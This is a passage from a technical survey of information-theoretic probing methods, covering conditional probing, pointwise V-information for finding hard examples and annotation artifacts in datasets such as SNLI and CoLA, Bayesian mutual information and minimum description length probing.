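Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect into one estimate. Precise studies should count for more. How much more depends on the sampling variance of each study, which the model receives, and on how far the true effects differ between studies, which it has to infer from the results. The probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision, and the floor used only the sampling variances. Garg could calculate both reference points exactly because he knew how the data arose. He then moved the model to noisier studies:

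| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The model's representation retained a similar share of the available information, so its lower raw score doesn't show that it got worse. The ceiling fell too, because noisy results carry less information about how far the true effects differ. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading, because the gain from adding R to B with linear decoders fell from 0.58 to 0.31 while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

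Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about language models, using only surface features of the text or game record:

- Researchers had reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Short letter sequences in the names of places around the world already explain 0.61 of the variance, but the published probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom above that. For locations within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes may show little beyond borough names and street numbers.
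- Othello-GPT is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour as play goes on. A floor that knows who placed each disc but ignores the colour changes scores 0.80. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares scores only 0.74. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81.
- Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, which is chance.
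- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier on the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98.

The ceiling improves on conditional probing, and stating the floor in advance is good practice. But U compares separate probes on B and R, so it has the fault that Hewitt and colleagues identified. In the example where B reveals 80% of labels and R the other 20%, the same formula in bits gives (0.2 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = −3, although R supplies everything that B lacks. Garg therefore also defines a conditional version, which replaces s(R) with the score of a probe on B and R together and equals 1 in this example.

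He proves that, with ideal predictors, U never exceeds the conditional version. A high U is therefore good evidence that the representation adds something, but a low U is ambiguous. For Othello he calculated both, and they agreed. Adding the network's vectors to the disc placements changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by +0.180 for "mine" and "theirs". For the user attributes he gives only the separate comparison, and he rightly concludes that the published scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The role-played conversations were written to reveal the attributes, which left the representation little room to improve on the baseline.

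The ceiling is also difficult to estimate. It is an upper limit only if the predictor on X has no computational limits, since a network can make information easier to use than it was in the input. With a linear decoder in the meta-analysis task, the estimated ceiling was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the share recovered was 95% instead of 78%. For the language models, Garg had no estimate of the ceiling and set it to 1, which can make U too low but not too high.

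### Uses on large language models

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) applies conditional probing to Qwen3-32B, a language model, acting as a customer-service agent. The agent calls software tools one after another, and a later call often uses the output of an earlier one. For example, one call may look up a user's number and another may use that number to find an order. A linear probe had to predict from the model's activations whether a given pair of calls was linked in this way.

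Position alone is informative, so the baseline used five numbers, such as the distance between the calls. It reached an AUC of 0.792 on 1,129 pairs. Adding the activations raised this to 0.869, a gain of 0.078 with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.127. A stronger baseline that also included the tool names reached 0.823 and reduced the gain to 0.041. Knowing which tools the agent called would therefore have provided about half of the original gain.

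For indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, the paper departs from this method. It subtracts the baseline's score from that of a probe on the activations alone, but still calls the difference a conditional contribution. This didn't affect the result on the customer-service data, because adding position to the activations did not help. On another benchmark, TaskBench, the same subtraction gave −0.02, and the paper concludes that the contribution vanishes, but a negative difference between separate probes can't support that conclusion.

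Many recent studies report only how a representation and a baseline perform separately. These comparisons are still useful because a conditional contribution is at least as large as a baselined one when the probes are close to their optimum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on hidden states with classifiers on the prompt. Hidden states were 7.4 percentage points better at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer, which is good evidence that they add information to the prompt's wording. They were 2.5 points worse at predicting correct answers to questions on obscure subjects, but they might still improve a classifier that also had the prompt. The same caution applies to *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), where a classifier on words alone slightly outperformed the hidden-state probe at recognizing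 reasoning steps that break a problem into parts.

A comparison is easier to trust when theory predicts its result. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. It then used linear probes to estimate the belief state, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the sequence so far. Because a model might track only the probabilities of the next token, the study measured how much better the probes did than controls, including one based on those probabilities. The probes' advantage was larger for processes where theory predicts a larger advantage. The study also found no advantage in a process where theory predicts none because belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other.

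### Practical faults

Adding R to the baseline enlarges the probe's input, often doubling it. For 17 tags and vectors of 768 numbers, a linear probe grows from 13,073 parameters to 26,129. Padding the baseline with zeros gives both probes the same number of parameters, but the extra weights never affect a prediction because their inputs are always zero. The probe on [B; R] can therefore overfit more, which biases the estimate downwards.

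Sun and Kazakov's experiment shows how large this bias can be. They repeated it with activations from a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights, which added 10,240 numbers to the baseline's five. The AUC fell by 0.053, even though a probe could have matched the baseline by ignoring the activations. This control is worth running whenever a conditional result is close to zero, because it shows how much the added dimensions alone reduce performance.

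Regularization is the usual remedy for overfitting, and it matters even for linear probes. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) found that linear probes on BERT generalized poorly when the penalty on their weights was too weak. But a single penalty strong enough to control thousands of activations may also shrink the weights on a small baseline, so the joint probe makes worse use of B than the baseline probe does. The 2021 paper learns a separate penalty for each parameter from the data. In its experiment on English parts of speech, this drove a group of weights to almost zero for every representation. The same approach would suit conditional probing, since it can shrink the weights on the unhelpful parts of R without shrinking those on B. A simpler precaution is to tune the penalty separately for each of the two probes.

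A positive result can also mislead, because conditioning on a baseline removes only the information that the chosen probes can extract from it. The baseline can be any feature that a researcher wants to rule out, such as the sentiment of a post in a hate-speech dataset. Suppose the baseline is the embedding layer, and it stores a property that depends entirely on the word in a form that a linear probe can't read. If a later layer makes the property linearly readable, that layer gets a positive conditional score even though context contributed nothing. The 0.22 bits for part of speech in RoBERTa may include some of this information.

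One way to check is to replace the embeddings with one-hot vectors, which have a separate coordinate for each word. A linear probe can then learn the tag frequencies of each word that is common enough in the training data, so making facts about those words easier to read no longer counts as a later layer's contribution. The problem remains for rare words, because the probe has too few examples to learn their tags from the baseline.

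## Pointwise V-information: difficult examples and annotation artifacts

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for any input and label. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply it to datasets instead of a network's layers. The input X is the text, and the decoder is an entire language model with all its weights trainable. A dataset is difficult for a model family V if its inputs hold little V-usable information about its labels.

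Researchers usually judge a dataset's difficulty by how far the best models fall short of people. That gap doesn't show which examples or features of the text make the dataset difficult. Accuracy is also hard to compare across datasets, because always guessing the most common label, which uses no information from the input, scores well on some and badly on others.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' main examples are three English datasets. SNLI and MultiNLI pair a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI covers more varied genres than SNLI. CoLA labels single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. SNLI has more BERT-usable information than the other two, so by this definition it is the easiest for BERT.

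SNLI and MultiNLI can be compared fairly because they have the same three labels. Comparing them with CoLA is less fair because CoLA has only two labels, which limits its label entropy to 1 bit, while three labels allow up to 1.58. BERT extracts about 1.19 bits from SNLI, so a two-label dataset that BERT solved perfectly would still count as harder than SNLI. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), which uses the pointwise version of the measure to shrink large training sets, lists comparison across different label sets as one of the measure's advantages. Dividing by the label entropy would make such comparisons more meaningful.

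### Scoring a single example

**Pointwise V-information (PVI)** splits the total into a score for each example:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

Here g′ is the decoder in V with the lowest expected loss when it sees the input, and g is the best decoder without the input. The score is positive if the input makes the correct label more probable. Averaged over the whole distribution, it equals the V-information:

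$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{PVI}(X \to Y)\right] = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X) = I_V(X \to Y).$$

The procedure needs only two trained models:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the training inputs and their labels. This is g′.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input. This is g, which can learn nothing except how common each label is.
3. For each held-out example, subtract g's log-probability of the correct label from that of g′.
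4. Average the scores to estimate the V-information.

Suppose two labels are equally common, so g gives each a probability of 0.5. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = +0.85 bits. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.02, the example scores log₂(0.02/0.5) = −4.64 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, but there is no minimum. With five examples of the first kind for every one of the second, g′ would be right 83% of the time, but the average score would be −0.07 bits.

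A single example may legitimately have a negative score, but a negative average means that the fine-tuned model did worse than a constant prediction.

The score of a single example is also less well defined than the average. Suppose V contains constant decoders and two others. One gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the first half of the data and 0.5 on the second half, while the other does the reverse. Both have the same expected loss, so the V-information is 0.42 bits whichever one training produces. But an example in the first half scores 0.85 bits with one decoder and zero with the other. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether PVI describes an example or just one training run.

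### Stable scores and wrong labels

On SNLI, pointwise V-information scores are fairly stable. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT four times with different random seeds, and the scores from any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.877. Scores from different models, such as BERT and GPT-2, had correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to CoLA having less usable information, which makes noise a larger part of each score. They would expect correlations near zero for a dataset with no usable information.

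Examples that BERT predicted correctly had a higher average PVI than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. A gap in this direction is almost guaranteed, because a wrong prediction means the model gave another label a higher probability than the correct one. But the gaps are large enough to show that BERT made many of its errors with high confidence.

Some of those errors come from the dataset's labels. One SNLI premise describes a woman laughing, the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the label is entailment. This example scored −7.90 bits, so BERT gave entailment a probability of about 0.001. In CoLA, "Cynthia chewed" is labeled ungrammatical and scored −3.51 bits, though the sentence is fine if "chew" needs no object. Both scores are among the ten lowest in their test sets.

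But a low score shows only that the model's prediction conflicts with the label. Another of SNLI's ten lowest scores, −8.71 bits, is for a pair whose premise has women enjoying a game of table tennis and whose hypothesis has them playing ping pong. The pair is correctly labeled as entailment, and BERT is wrong. Still, *People Make Better Edits* (2023), which scored edited examples for detecting sexism and hate speech, also observes that negative PVI often indicates a wrong label. PVI is therefore a good way to choose which labels a person should check first, but a poor reason to delete or change them automatically.

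Some examples that are hard for models are also hard for people. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that examples had higher PVI on average when more annotators agreed with the official label. The relation is weak for individual examples. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations of 0.32 on MultiNLI and 0.34 on SNLI between the original PVI scores and agreement among five annotators.

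### The supposed threshold at 0.5 bits

Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that predictions start to fail at about the same score, 0.5 bits, in all three datasets. The point of failure follows from the number of labels and how common each one is, but the researchers present the similarity as a regularity that accuracy could not have revealed, because the datasets have different labels.

Take two labels and suppose that g has learned their frequencies. If the correct label has frequency π, the model predicts it when g′ gives it a probability above 0.5, which means

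$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) > \log_2\frac{0.5}{\pi} = -1 - \log_2 \pi.$$

| Frequency of the correct label | Score above which the prediction is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.32 |
| 0.3 | +0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.85 |

With balanced labels, the threshold is zero. With unbalanced labels, the threshold is positive for the rare label and negative for the common one. Suppose the label frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9. If the rare label is correct and the input raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the input scores +2 bits, but the model still gets it wrong. The model gets an input right despite a score of −0.58 bits when the common label is correct and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

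With three equally common labels, predictions switch from wrong to right somewhere within a range of PVI values, not at a single threshold. A prediction is certainly right above log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits, where the correct label has more than half the probability, and certainly wrong below zero. If the model gives nearly all the probability to two labels, the switch comes close to 0.58 bits, which probably explains the threshold of 0.5 for SNLI and MultiNLI. CoLA has two labels, and 0.5 bits cannot be the threshold for both labels. With sixteen equally common labels, the uncertain range would run from 0 to 3 bits.

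Using a fixed cut-off to clean data is therefore risky. Removing every example with a negative score would discard some common-label examples that the model predicts correctly and keep some rare-label examples that it gets wrong.

### Finding annotation artifacts

An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way people built a dataset, that lets a model predict the label without the skill the dataset is meant to test. To look for artifacts, Ethayarajh and colleagues transform the inputs to keep only one attribute, fine-tune a new model on the result and measure how much usable information about the label remains. The table shows BERT's mean PVI in bits for each class in SNLI.

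| Class | Original | Words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Words shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

Shuffling the words preserves 92% to 95% of the score in every class, so BERT can do nearly as well on SNLI with the words in random order. A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model understands sentence structure. Because the model in this experiment was trained on shuffled text, the result does not show that a model trained on normal sentences ignores word order.

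The result for the hypothesis is more worrying, because the hypothesis alone provides about half the original score, even though no one should be able to tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without seeing the premise. The premise alone provides almost nothing, but adding it to the hypothesis roughly doubles the score. Most of what the premise contributes is therefore available only when combined with the hypothesis, which is how the task is meant to work.

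Words that the two sentences share are most useful for identifying entailment. This overlap may not be an artifact, since repeating part of the premise is a natural way to write something it entails. Whether a predictive feature counts as an artifact depends on what the dataset is supposed to test, so we can't decide that by measuring information in bits.

In a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, 50 potentially offensive words carry most of the BERT-usable information about the label. The full text holds 0.724 bits, and 0.490 bits (68%) remained when Ethayarajh and colleagues removed everything except those words. They warn that a model could do well by matching the words while missing subtler hate speech. Some reliance on them is desirable, since slurs are evidence of hate speech, but a test that a model can mostly solve with a short word list is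 a poor measure of how it handles harder cases.

They also checked whether the 50 words matter only because they make a post sound negative. Using the conditional V-information of Hewitt and colleagues, they found that the words add 0.482 bits for a model that already has the post's sentiment. That is nearly the full 0.490 bits, so sentiment seems to explain almost none of the words' predictive power. However, the sentiment came from an automatic classifier with three possible outputs. If that classifier was inaccurate, conditioning on it would have removed little information even if sentiment does explain much of the words' predictive power.

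### Slices and single words

The figure for each SNLI class is an average over a slice, a chosen subset of the data. These averages can show where a dataset is hard. For example, entailment pairs with no words in common have the lowest average PVI, while contradictions with no words in common have the highest.

A slice's average PVI is not the same as its V-information, because g and g′ were trained on the whole dataset. In the slice of SNLI that contains only entailment pairs, every example has the same label, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the V-information is zero. The slice's average PVI is still 1.188 bits, because g spreads its probability over all three labels. The average measures how much the text helps a model predict the label when the slice is not part of its input.

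Scores from different transformations of the same example are not comparable either. One neutral SNLI pair scored higher after its words were shuffled, although shuffling lowers the average score. The two scores come from different models, each fitted to a whole dataset, so the higher score does not show that word order was harmful in that pair.

Testing every word by transformation would require a new model for each one. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead keep g′ fixed and delete one word at a time. For a word t and a class C, they take the set D of examples in C that contain t, and compute the average rise in loss:

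$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D}\left[\log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g'[x_{\neg t}](y)\right],$$

where x₋ₜ, written with a negation sign in the formula, is the text without t. In SNLI contradictions, deleting "Nobody" raises the loss by 7.26 bits, "not" by 4.90 and "cat" by 2.09. In the hate-speech data, the strongest indicators of hate speech are racial and homophobic slurs. Variants of the same slurs that are common within African-American English instead indicate the label "offensive", even in posts that use them inoffensively. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as a hint of bias in the labels.

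Deleting a word can change the right answer, so a large rise in loss does not always indicate an artifact. Removing "not" from a hypothesis can turn a contradiction into an entailment. In CoLA, the words that most strongly indicate ungrammatical sentences include "is", "was", "of" and "to". Deleting "to" from CoLA's ungrammatical sentence "Sue gave to Bill a book" makes it grammatical, so even a model that classified every sentence correctly would show a large rise in loss. The result for "cat" is better evidence of an artifact, since nothing about cats makes a hypothesis contradict its premise.

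### Dependence on the training data

PVI depends on the distribution that an example comes from. "That was great!" with the label "positive" could be a film review or a restaurant review, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect its PVI to differ between the two. The amount of training data should not matter in principle, but it does when data are scarce, because the fine-tuned model may be far from the best decoder in V. For SNLI, the V-information estimated with BERT was as high with 80% of the training set as with all of it, so more data of the same kind would probably not change the estimate much.

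Scores for individual examples also changed as the SNLI models trained longer and overfitted. BERT's scores after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores after two passes, but only 0.76 with its scores after ten. Scoring examples that the model was trained on is even riskier, because a model that has memorized a wrong label will give it a high PVI. Cross-validation avoids this by scoring each example with a model that was not trained on it.

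*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used cross-validation to study comments that Reddit's volunteer moderators had approved or removed. The 24,000 cases came from 24 communities and included equal numbers of approvals and removals, so the study used the label frequencies in place of the null model g. Cases on which human moderators had disagreed had lower pointwise V-information than cases that people had decided without dispute. Cases in which a person overruled an automated moderator had higher values.

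Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder, but PVI can't show that the difficulty is inherent, because their classifier read only the comment, while a moderator may also know the conversation and the user's history. They also found that PVI was the strongest predictor of whether Llama 70B, a separate language model, agreed with an individual moderator. A rise of two standard deviations in PVI multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.65. With balanced labels, a positive PVI means that the classifier predicted the final decision correctly, so this result partly reflects the tendency of different models to succeed on the same cases.

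PVI scores also may not match other evidence of difficulty. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang et al., 2023) compared film reviews with versions that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. Earlier work had found the edited reviews harder for models, but their PVI was slightly higher than the originals', though the difference was not statistically significant.

### PVI from prompts

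Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute, so Lu and colleagues instead prompt one model twice. The first prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new input. The second contains the same labels with the inputs left blank. They define in-context PVI as the log-probability of the correct label under the first prompt minus its log-probability under the second.

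They tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on seven datasets. With the largest, a version of GPT-3, accuracy was 97% on the 20% of MultiNLI examples with the highest scores and zero on the 20% with the lowest. This result is weaker than it looks, because the score and the prediction come from the same probabilities.

The scores depend noticeably on the prompt. The median correlation between scores from different sets of solved examples was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in the average score across sets and describe the estimates as stable. However, the average can be stable even when individual scores change a lot, and the method is meant to score individual examples.

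The blank prompt also does not make the model learn the label frequencies. With three equally common labels, PVI could not exceed 1.58 bits if the null model had learned them. GPT-3's average PVI for correct predictions was 2.57 bits on MultiNLI and 2.51 on SNLI. The blank prompt must often have given the correct label much less than a third of the probability, so part of the score reflects a poor guess without the input rather than information in the input. V-information has the same problem when no decoder in V can match the label frequencies.

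Lu and colleagues rightly advise using the scores only for comparison within a set. They also repeat the claim of a common threshold for wrong predictions, but with prompts the threshold depends on the probabilities the blank prompt produces. In-context PVI was negatively correlated with annotator agreement for most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and they recommend fine-tuning for small models.

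### Unit tests for datasets

*Data Checklist* defines ten standard tests for artifacts, modelled on software unit tests. Each test compares an estimate of V-information with a small tolerance, usually 0.01 bits. For a feature such as the profanity in a post, an applicability test checks that the feature alone is informative. An insufficiency test checks that the full text adds information beyond the feature, and an exclusivity test checks that nothing informative remains once the feature is removed.

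An experiment on the hate-speech dataset with a different model (DistilGPT2) and another list of offensive words gave a result similar to that of Ethayarajh and colleagues. The list provided 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits, so the full text adds about 0.086 bits. The dataset therefore passes an insufficiency test with a tolerance of 0.01 but fails one with a tolerance of 0.1.

On SNLI, the words shared by the premise and hypothesis contained 0.289 of the 0.969 bits of usable information for T5. The 0.969-bit total is not directly comparable with BERT's 1.19 bits because T5 generates the label as text and its score is averaged over the label's tokens.

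The tests also revealed an artifact in data for training language models on human preferences. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the model must predict which of two Reddit comments received more votes:

| Information available | Usable bits |
|---|---|
| Both comments | 0.117 |
| Difference in length only | 0.066 |
| Both comments, beyond the difference in length | 0.069 |
| Comments padded to equal length | 0.031 |
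| Both comments, beyond the padded versions | 0.073 |

Length alone supplies more than half as much information as the comments themselves, so a model trained on these preferences may learn to write long responses. When *Data Checklist* removed pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, the trained model's average response fell from 109 words to 57, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.

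The padded comments and the information beyond them should together provide at least as much information as the original comments, but their estimates add up to 0.104 bits instead of 0.117. The estimates must therefore be off by at least 0.013 bits in total, which is more than the tolerance of 0.01. Errors of this size are too small to change the finding about length, but they might change the finding that rare words hold only 0.006 bits and so fail the applicability test.

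PVI also served to filter the training data. Removing pairs with negative PVI from a dataset about harmless responses left 35,000 of 43,000 pairs. A model trained on the remaining pairs gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other one in 64.6% of unfiltered test pairs, compared with 60.4% without filtering and 60.7% after removing pairs at random. On a second dataset, filtering removed almost half of the pairs and raised this figure by only 0.5 points, while another measure of accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Calculating the V-information of a filtered dataset requires training new models, because the old ones learned from the removed examples.

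*Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning Using Pointwise V-Usable Information* (2024) uses PVI scores as a proxy for task similarity to choose which tasks to train together.

### Text written for machine readers

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used PVI to test whether online text has become easier for AI systems to act on. They coined the term "mecha-nudge" for when someone changes how they present a choice in a way that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. The change does not have to be deliberate, since a seller might copy a successful competitor.

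They sampled about 500,000 product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the same number from after it. GPT-5-mini labeled each listing "select" or "pass", with instructions to be very selective. They kept equal numbers of each label and fine-tuned two Llama-3.1-8B models for each period, one with the listing as input and one without it. The average PVI on held-out listings was 0.645 bits before ChatGPT and 0.788 bits after. Balanced labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so the average could have risen by at most 0.355 bits, and the actual rise of 0.143 bits is 40% of that.

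Several checks support the result. Controlling for price, reviews, ratings and listing length reduced the rise only to 0.117 bits. When GPT-5-mini rewrote older listings without changing their facts, PVI rose by just 0.018 bits, so AI-written prose does not explain the change. PVI did not rise for official descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates. In a study with human readers, the information they could use changed by −0.015 bits (95% interval −0.044 to 0.014).

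A higher PVI means that GPT-5-mini's decision is easier to predict from the listing, not that the model selects the listing more often. According to Frey and Ethayarajh, words such as "scarce" and words such as "junk" both make the decision more predictable.

Balancing the answers complicates the interpretation. Frey and Ethayarajh balanced them because a model trained on very uneven labels tends to learn little besides their frequencies, which makes PVI noisy. Balancing left about 154,000 of the earlier listings but only 45,000 of the later ones, so the rarer answer must have made up about 15% of the earlier sample and 4.5% of the later one. Before balancing, the answers had an entropy of about 0.62 bits in the first period and 0.26 bits in the second, so the usable information about these decisions may well have fallen in the actual marketplace.

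A rarer choice may also be easier to recognize in a balanced sample, because only the most distinctive listings qualify for it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since another model, Gemma 3, gave less uneven answers that showed a similar rise of 0.123 bits. The later period also had a smaller training set, which would tend to lower that period's estimate rather than raise it.

The timing is consistent with sellers adapting to AI. The rise appeared in early 2023, shrank over the following year and grew again after October 2024, when ChatGPT could first search current listings. But Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that the data are observational and cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

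## Ease of extraction when data are limited

Because V-information depends only on the best decoder in a family, two representations can have the same V-information even if a probe learns much faster from one than from the other.

Suppose a language has 10,000 equally common words and each word has a fixed label, 0 for half of them and 1 for the rest. Compare two ways of representing a word:

- The one-hot code has 10,000 coordinates, one for each word. The word's own coordinate is 1 and the others are 0.
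- The label code has ten coordinates, each +1 or −1. One coordinate gives the label, and the other nine are unrelated to it.

A linear decoder can extract the full bit from either code. It needs a separate weight for every word with the one-hot code, but only one large weight with the label code. If a linear probe is trained on 100 random tokens, the one-hot code gives it no basis for predicting the labels of words outside the sample, which make up about 99% of new tokens. With the label code, 100 examples are more than enough to identify the coordinate that matters, so the probe can also label words outside the sample.

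### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* proposes a measure that depends on the amount of data. It replaces the best decoder with a Bayesian agent, which consists of a set of possible decoders with parameters θ and a prior, meaning a probability for each decoder before any data arrive. After N labelled examples, written d_N, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities. The agent then predicts by averaging over the decoders:

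$$q(y \mid r, d_N) = \int q(y \mid r, \theta)\, q(\theta \mid d_N)\, d\theta.$$

The agent also has a prediction q(y | d_N) for when it cannot see R. **Bayesian mutual information** is the difference between the two cross-entropies:

$$I_q(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_q(Y \mid d_N) - H_q(Y \mid R, d_N).$$

Both averages run over the true distribution, so confidence alone earns the agent nothing.

With the one-hot code, an agent that knows each word has a fixed label, but not which label, gains one bit on words it has seen and nothing on the others. Its average gain is 0.01 bits after 100 examples, 0.63 after 10,000 and 0.90 after about 23,000. With the label code, the agent considers 20 rules, in which the label equals one of the ten coordinates or the opposite of one. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so after ten examples only the right rule is left in about 98%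 of samples, and the gain is close to one bit.

Both curves eventually approach one bit. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information converges to I(Y;R) as N grows if the agent's set of decoders includes the true distribution and some regularity conditions hold. If the set excludes the true distribution, the limit is the V-information for that set. A sufficiently flexible agent would therefore converge to the same value on every injective layer of a network, but at different rates.

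Processing can raise Bayesian mutual information. The proof uses a count r from a Poisson distribution. Say the mean is 10 and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r−10)). An agent that knows the form of this rule but not the mean cannot tell whether a count of 12 is high or low. If someone subtracts 10 first, the agent sees 2 and can give the label 1 its correct probability of 0.88 without any data. Subtraction is reversible, so the ordinary mutual information stays the same. The agent benefits because the person who chose the processing step already knew the mean. A pretrained network helps a probe in much the same way, because its weights reflect far more text than the probe's labelled sample.

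Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Let Y and R be independent coin tosses, and let the agent start out believing that they match with probability 2/3. Its loss without R is one bit. With R, it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} = 1.085 \text{ bits},$$

so R provides −0.085 bits. Optional ignorance rules this out for V-information, but a Bayesian agent may not yet have enough data to know that it should ignore R.

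### Learning curves for four languages

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For each of 50 sample sizes, they picked a random probe design with up to two hidden layers and trained it on every representation.

In English, vectors from ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made part-of-speech information easier to extract than those from BERT or RoBERTa did. In Marathi, Basque and Turkish, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. Another comparison used a random vector for each word, which is close to a one-hot code. On English parts of speech, these random vectors provided much less information than fastText when samples were small, but nearly as much when the whole treebank was used. The theory predicts this because both sets of vectors identify the word. The curves for dependency labels were still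 rising when the data ran out, so their final heights do not estimate the limit.

Some of the negative information that BERT-like vectors gave for dependency labels in small samples may come from a shortcut in the experiment and not from the vectors. Averaging over every possible perceptron is infeasible, so the experiment used only the most probable parameters, which amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The prior was wide, with a standard deviation of 10, so the penalty was weak. A full average over all the decoders that fit a handful of examples would usually be less confident than a single one of them.

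### Model evidence and description length

Bayesian mutual information measures how well the agent predicts after N examples. One can instead add up its losses along the way. By the chain rule of probability, the sum has a simple meaning:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 q(y_n \mid r_n, d_{n-1}) = -\log_2 q(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid r_1, \dots, r_N).$$

The probability on the right is the **model evidence**, the probability that the agent gave to all the observed labels before seeing any of them. For 100 tokens under the one-hot code, the sum is about 99.5 bits, since each new word adds one bit and repeated words add nothing. Under the label code, it is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, the number needed to single out one rule among 20.

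*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, by Immer and colleagues, scores representations by their evidence. For each representation, the method chooses the prior that gives the highest evidence, from a family that covers linear probes and perceptrons with one or two hidden layers, with penalties of varying strength on the weights. Evidence is low for a probe too simple to fit the labels, and also for one flexible enough to fit almost any labels, because such a probe spreads its probability over many possible labelings.

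Choosing the prior after seeing the labels could make the evidence useless for ranking representations. A prior that put all its weight on the correct table of 10,000 labels would give the one-hot code perfect evidence. Immer and colleagues use much more generic priors. These concern the probe's shape and the likely size of its weights, not the label of any particular word, and the ranking depends on this restriction.

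Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for verb tense, while BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in all six languages and for grammatical case except in Turkish. In Turkish, fastText had higher evidence on every word-level task. Immer and colleagues suggest that this is because fastText builds a word's vector from pieces of the word, and Turkish builds words from strings of suffixes. A non-linear probe was usually best for the word-level and dependency tasks, which counts against using linear probes by default.

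The result for random vectors is weaker than it sounds because the experiment drew a new random vector for each token, or one for each distinct word, so the vectors contained either nothing about the label or only the word's identity. An untrained transformer is a harder test because its states depend on the whole context. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that researchers cannot use a single score for inductive bias to test competing explanations of how the bias arises. This matters for research on training, but less for ranking representations.

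*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the same kind of sum as the length of a code for the labels. A sender transmits a small block of labels, sender and receiver both train the same probe on it, and the probe's predictions shorten the code for the next block. This repeats through the dataset. For 950,028 tokens with vectors from ELMo's first layer, the real part-of-speech tags took 96,000 bits and a control task's random tags took 515,000. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. A second version of the method, which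 transmits the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results.

### A target loss instead of a sample size

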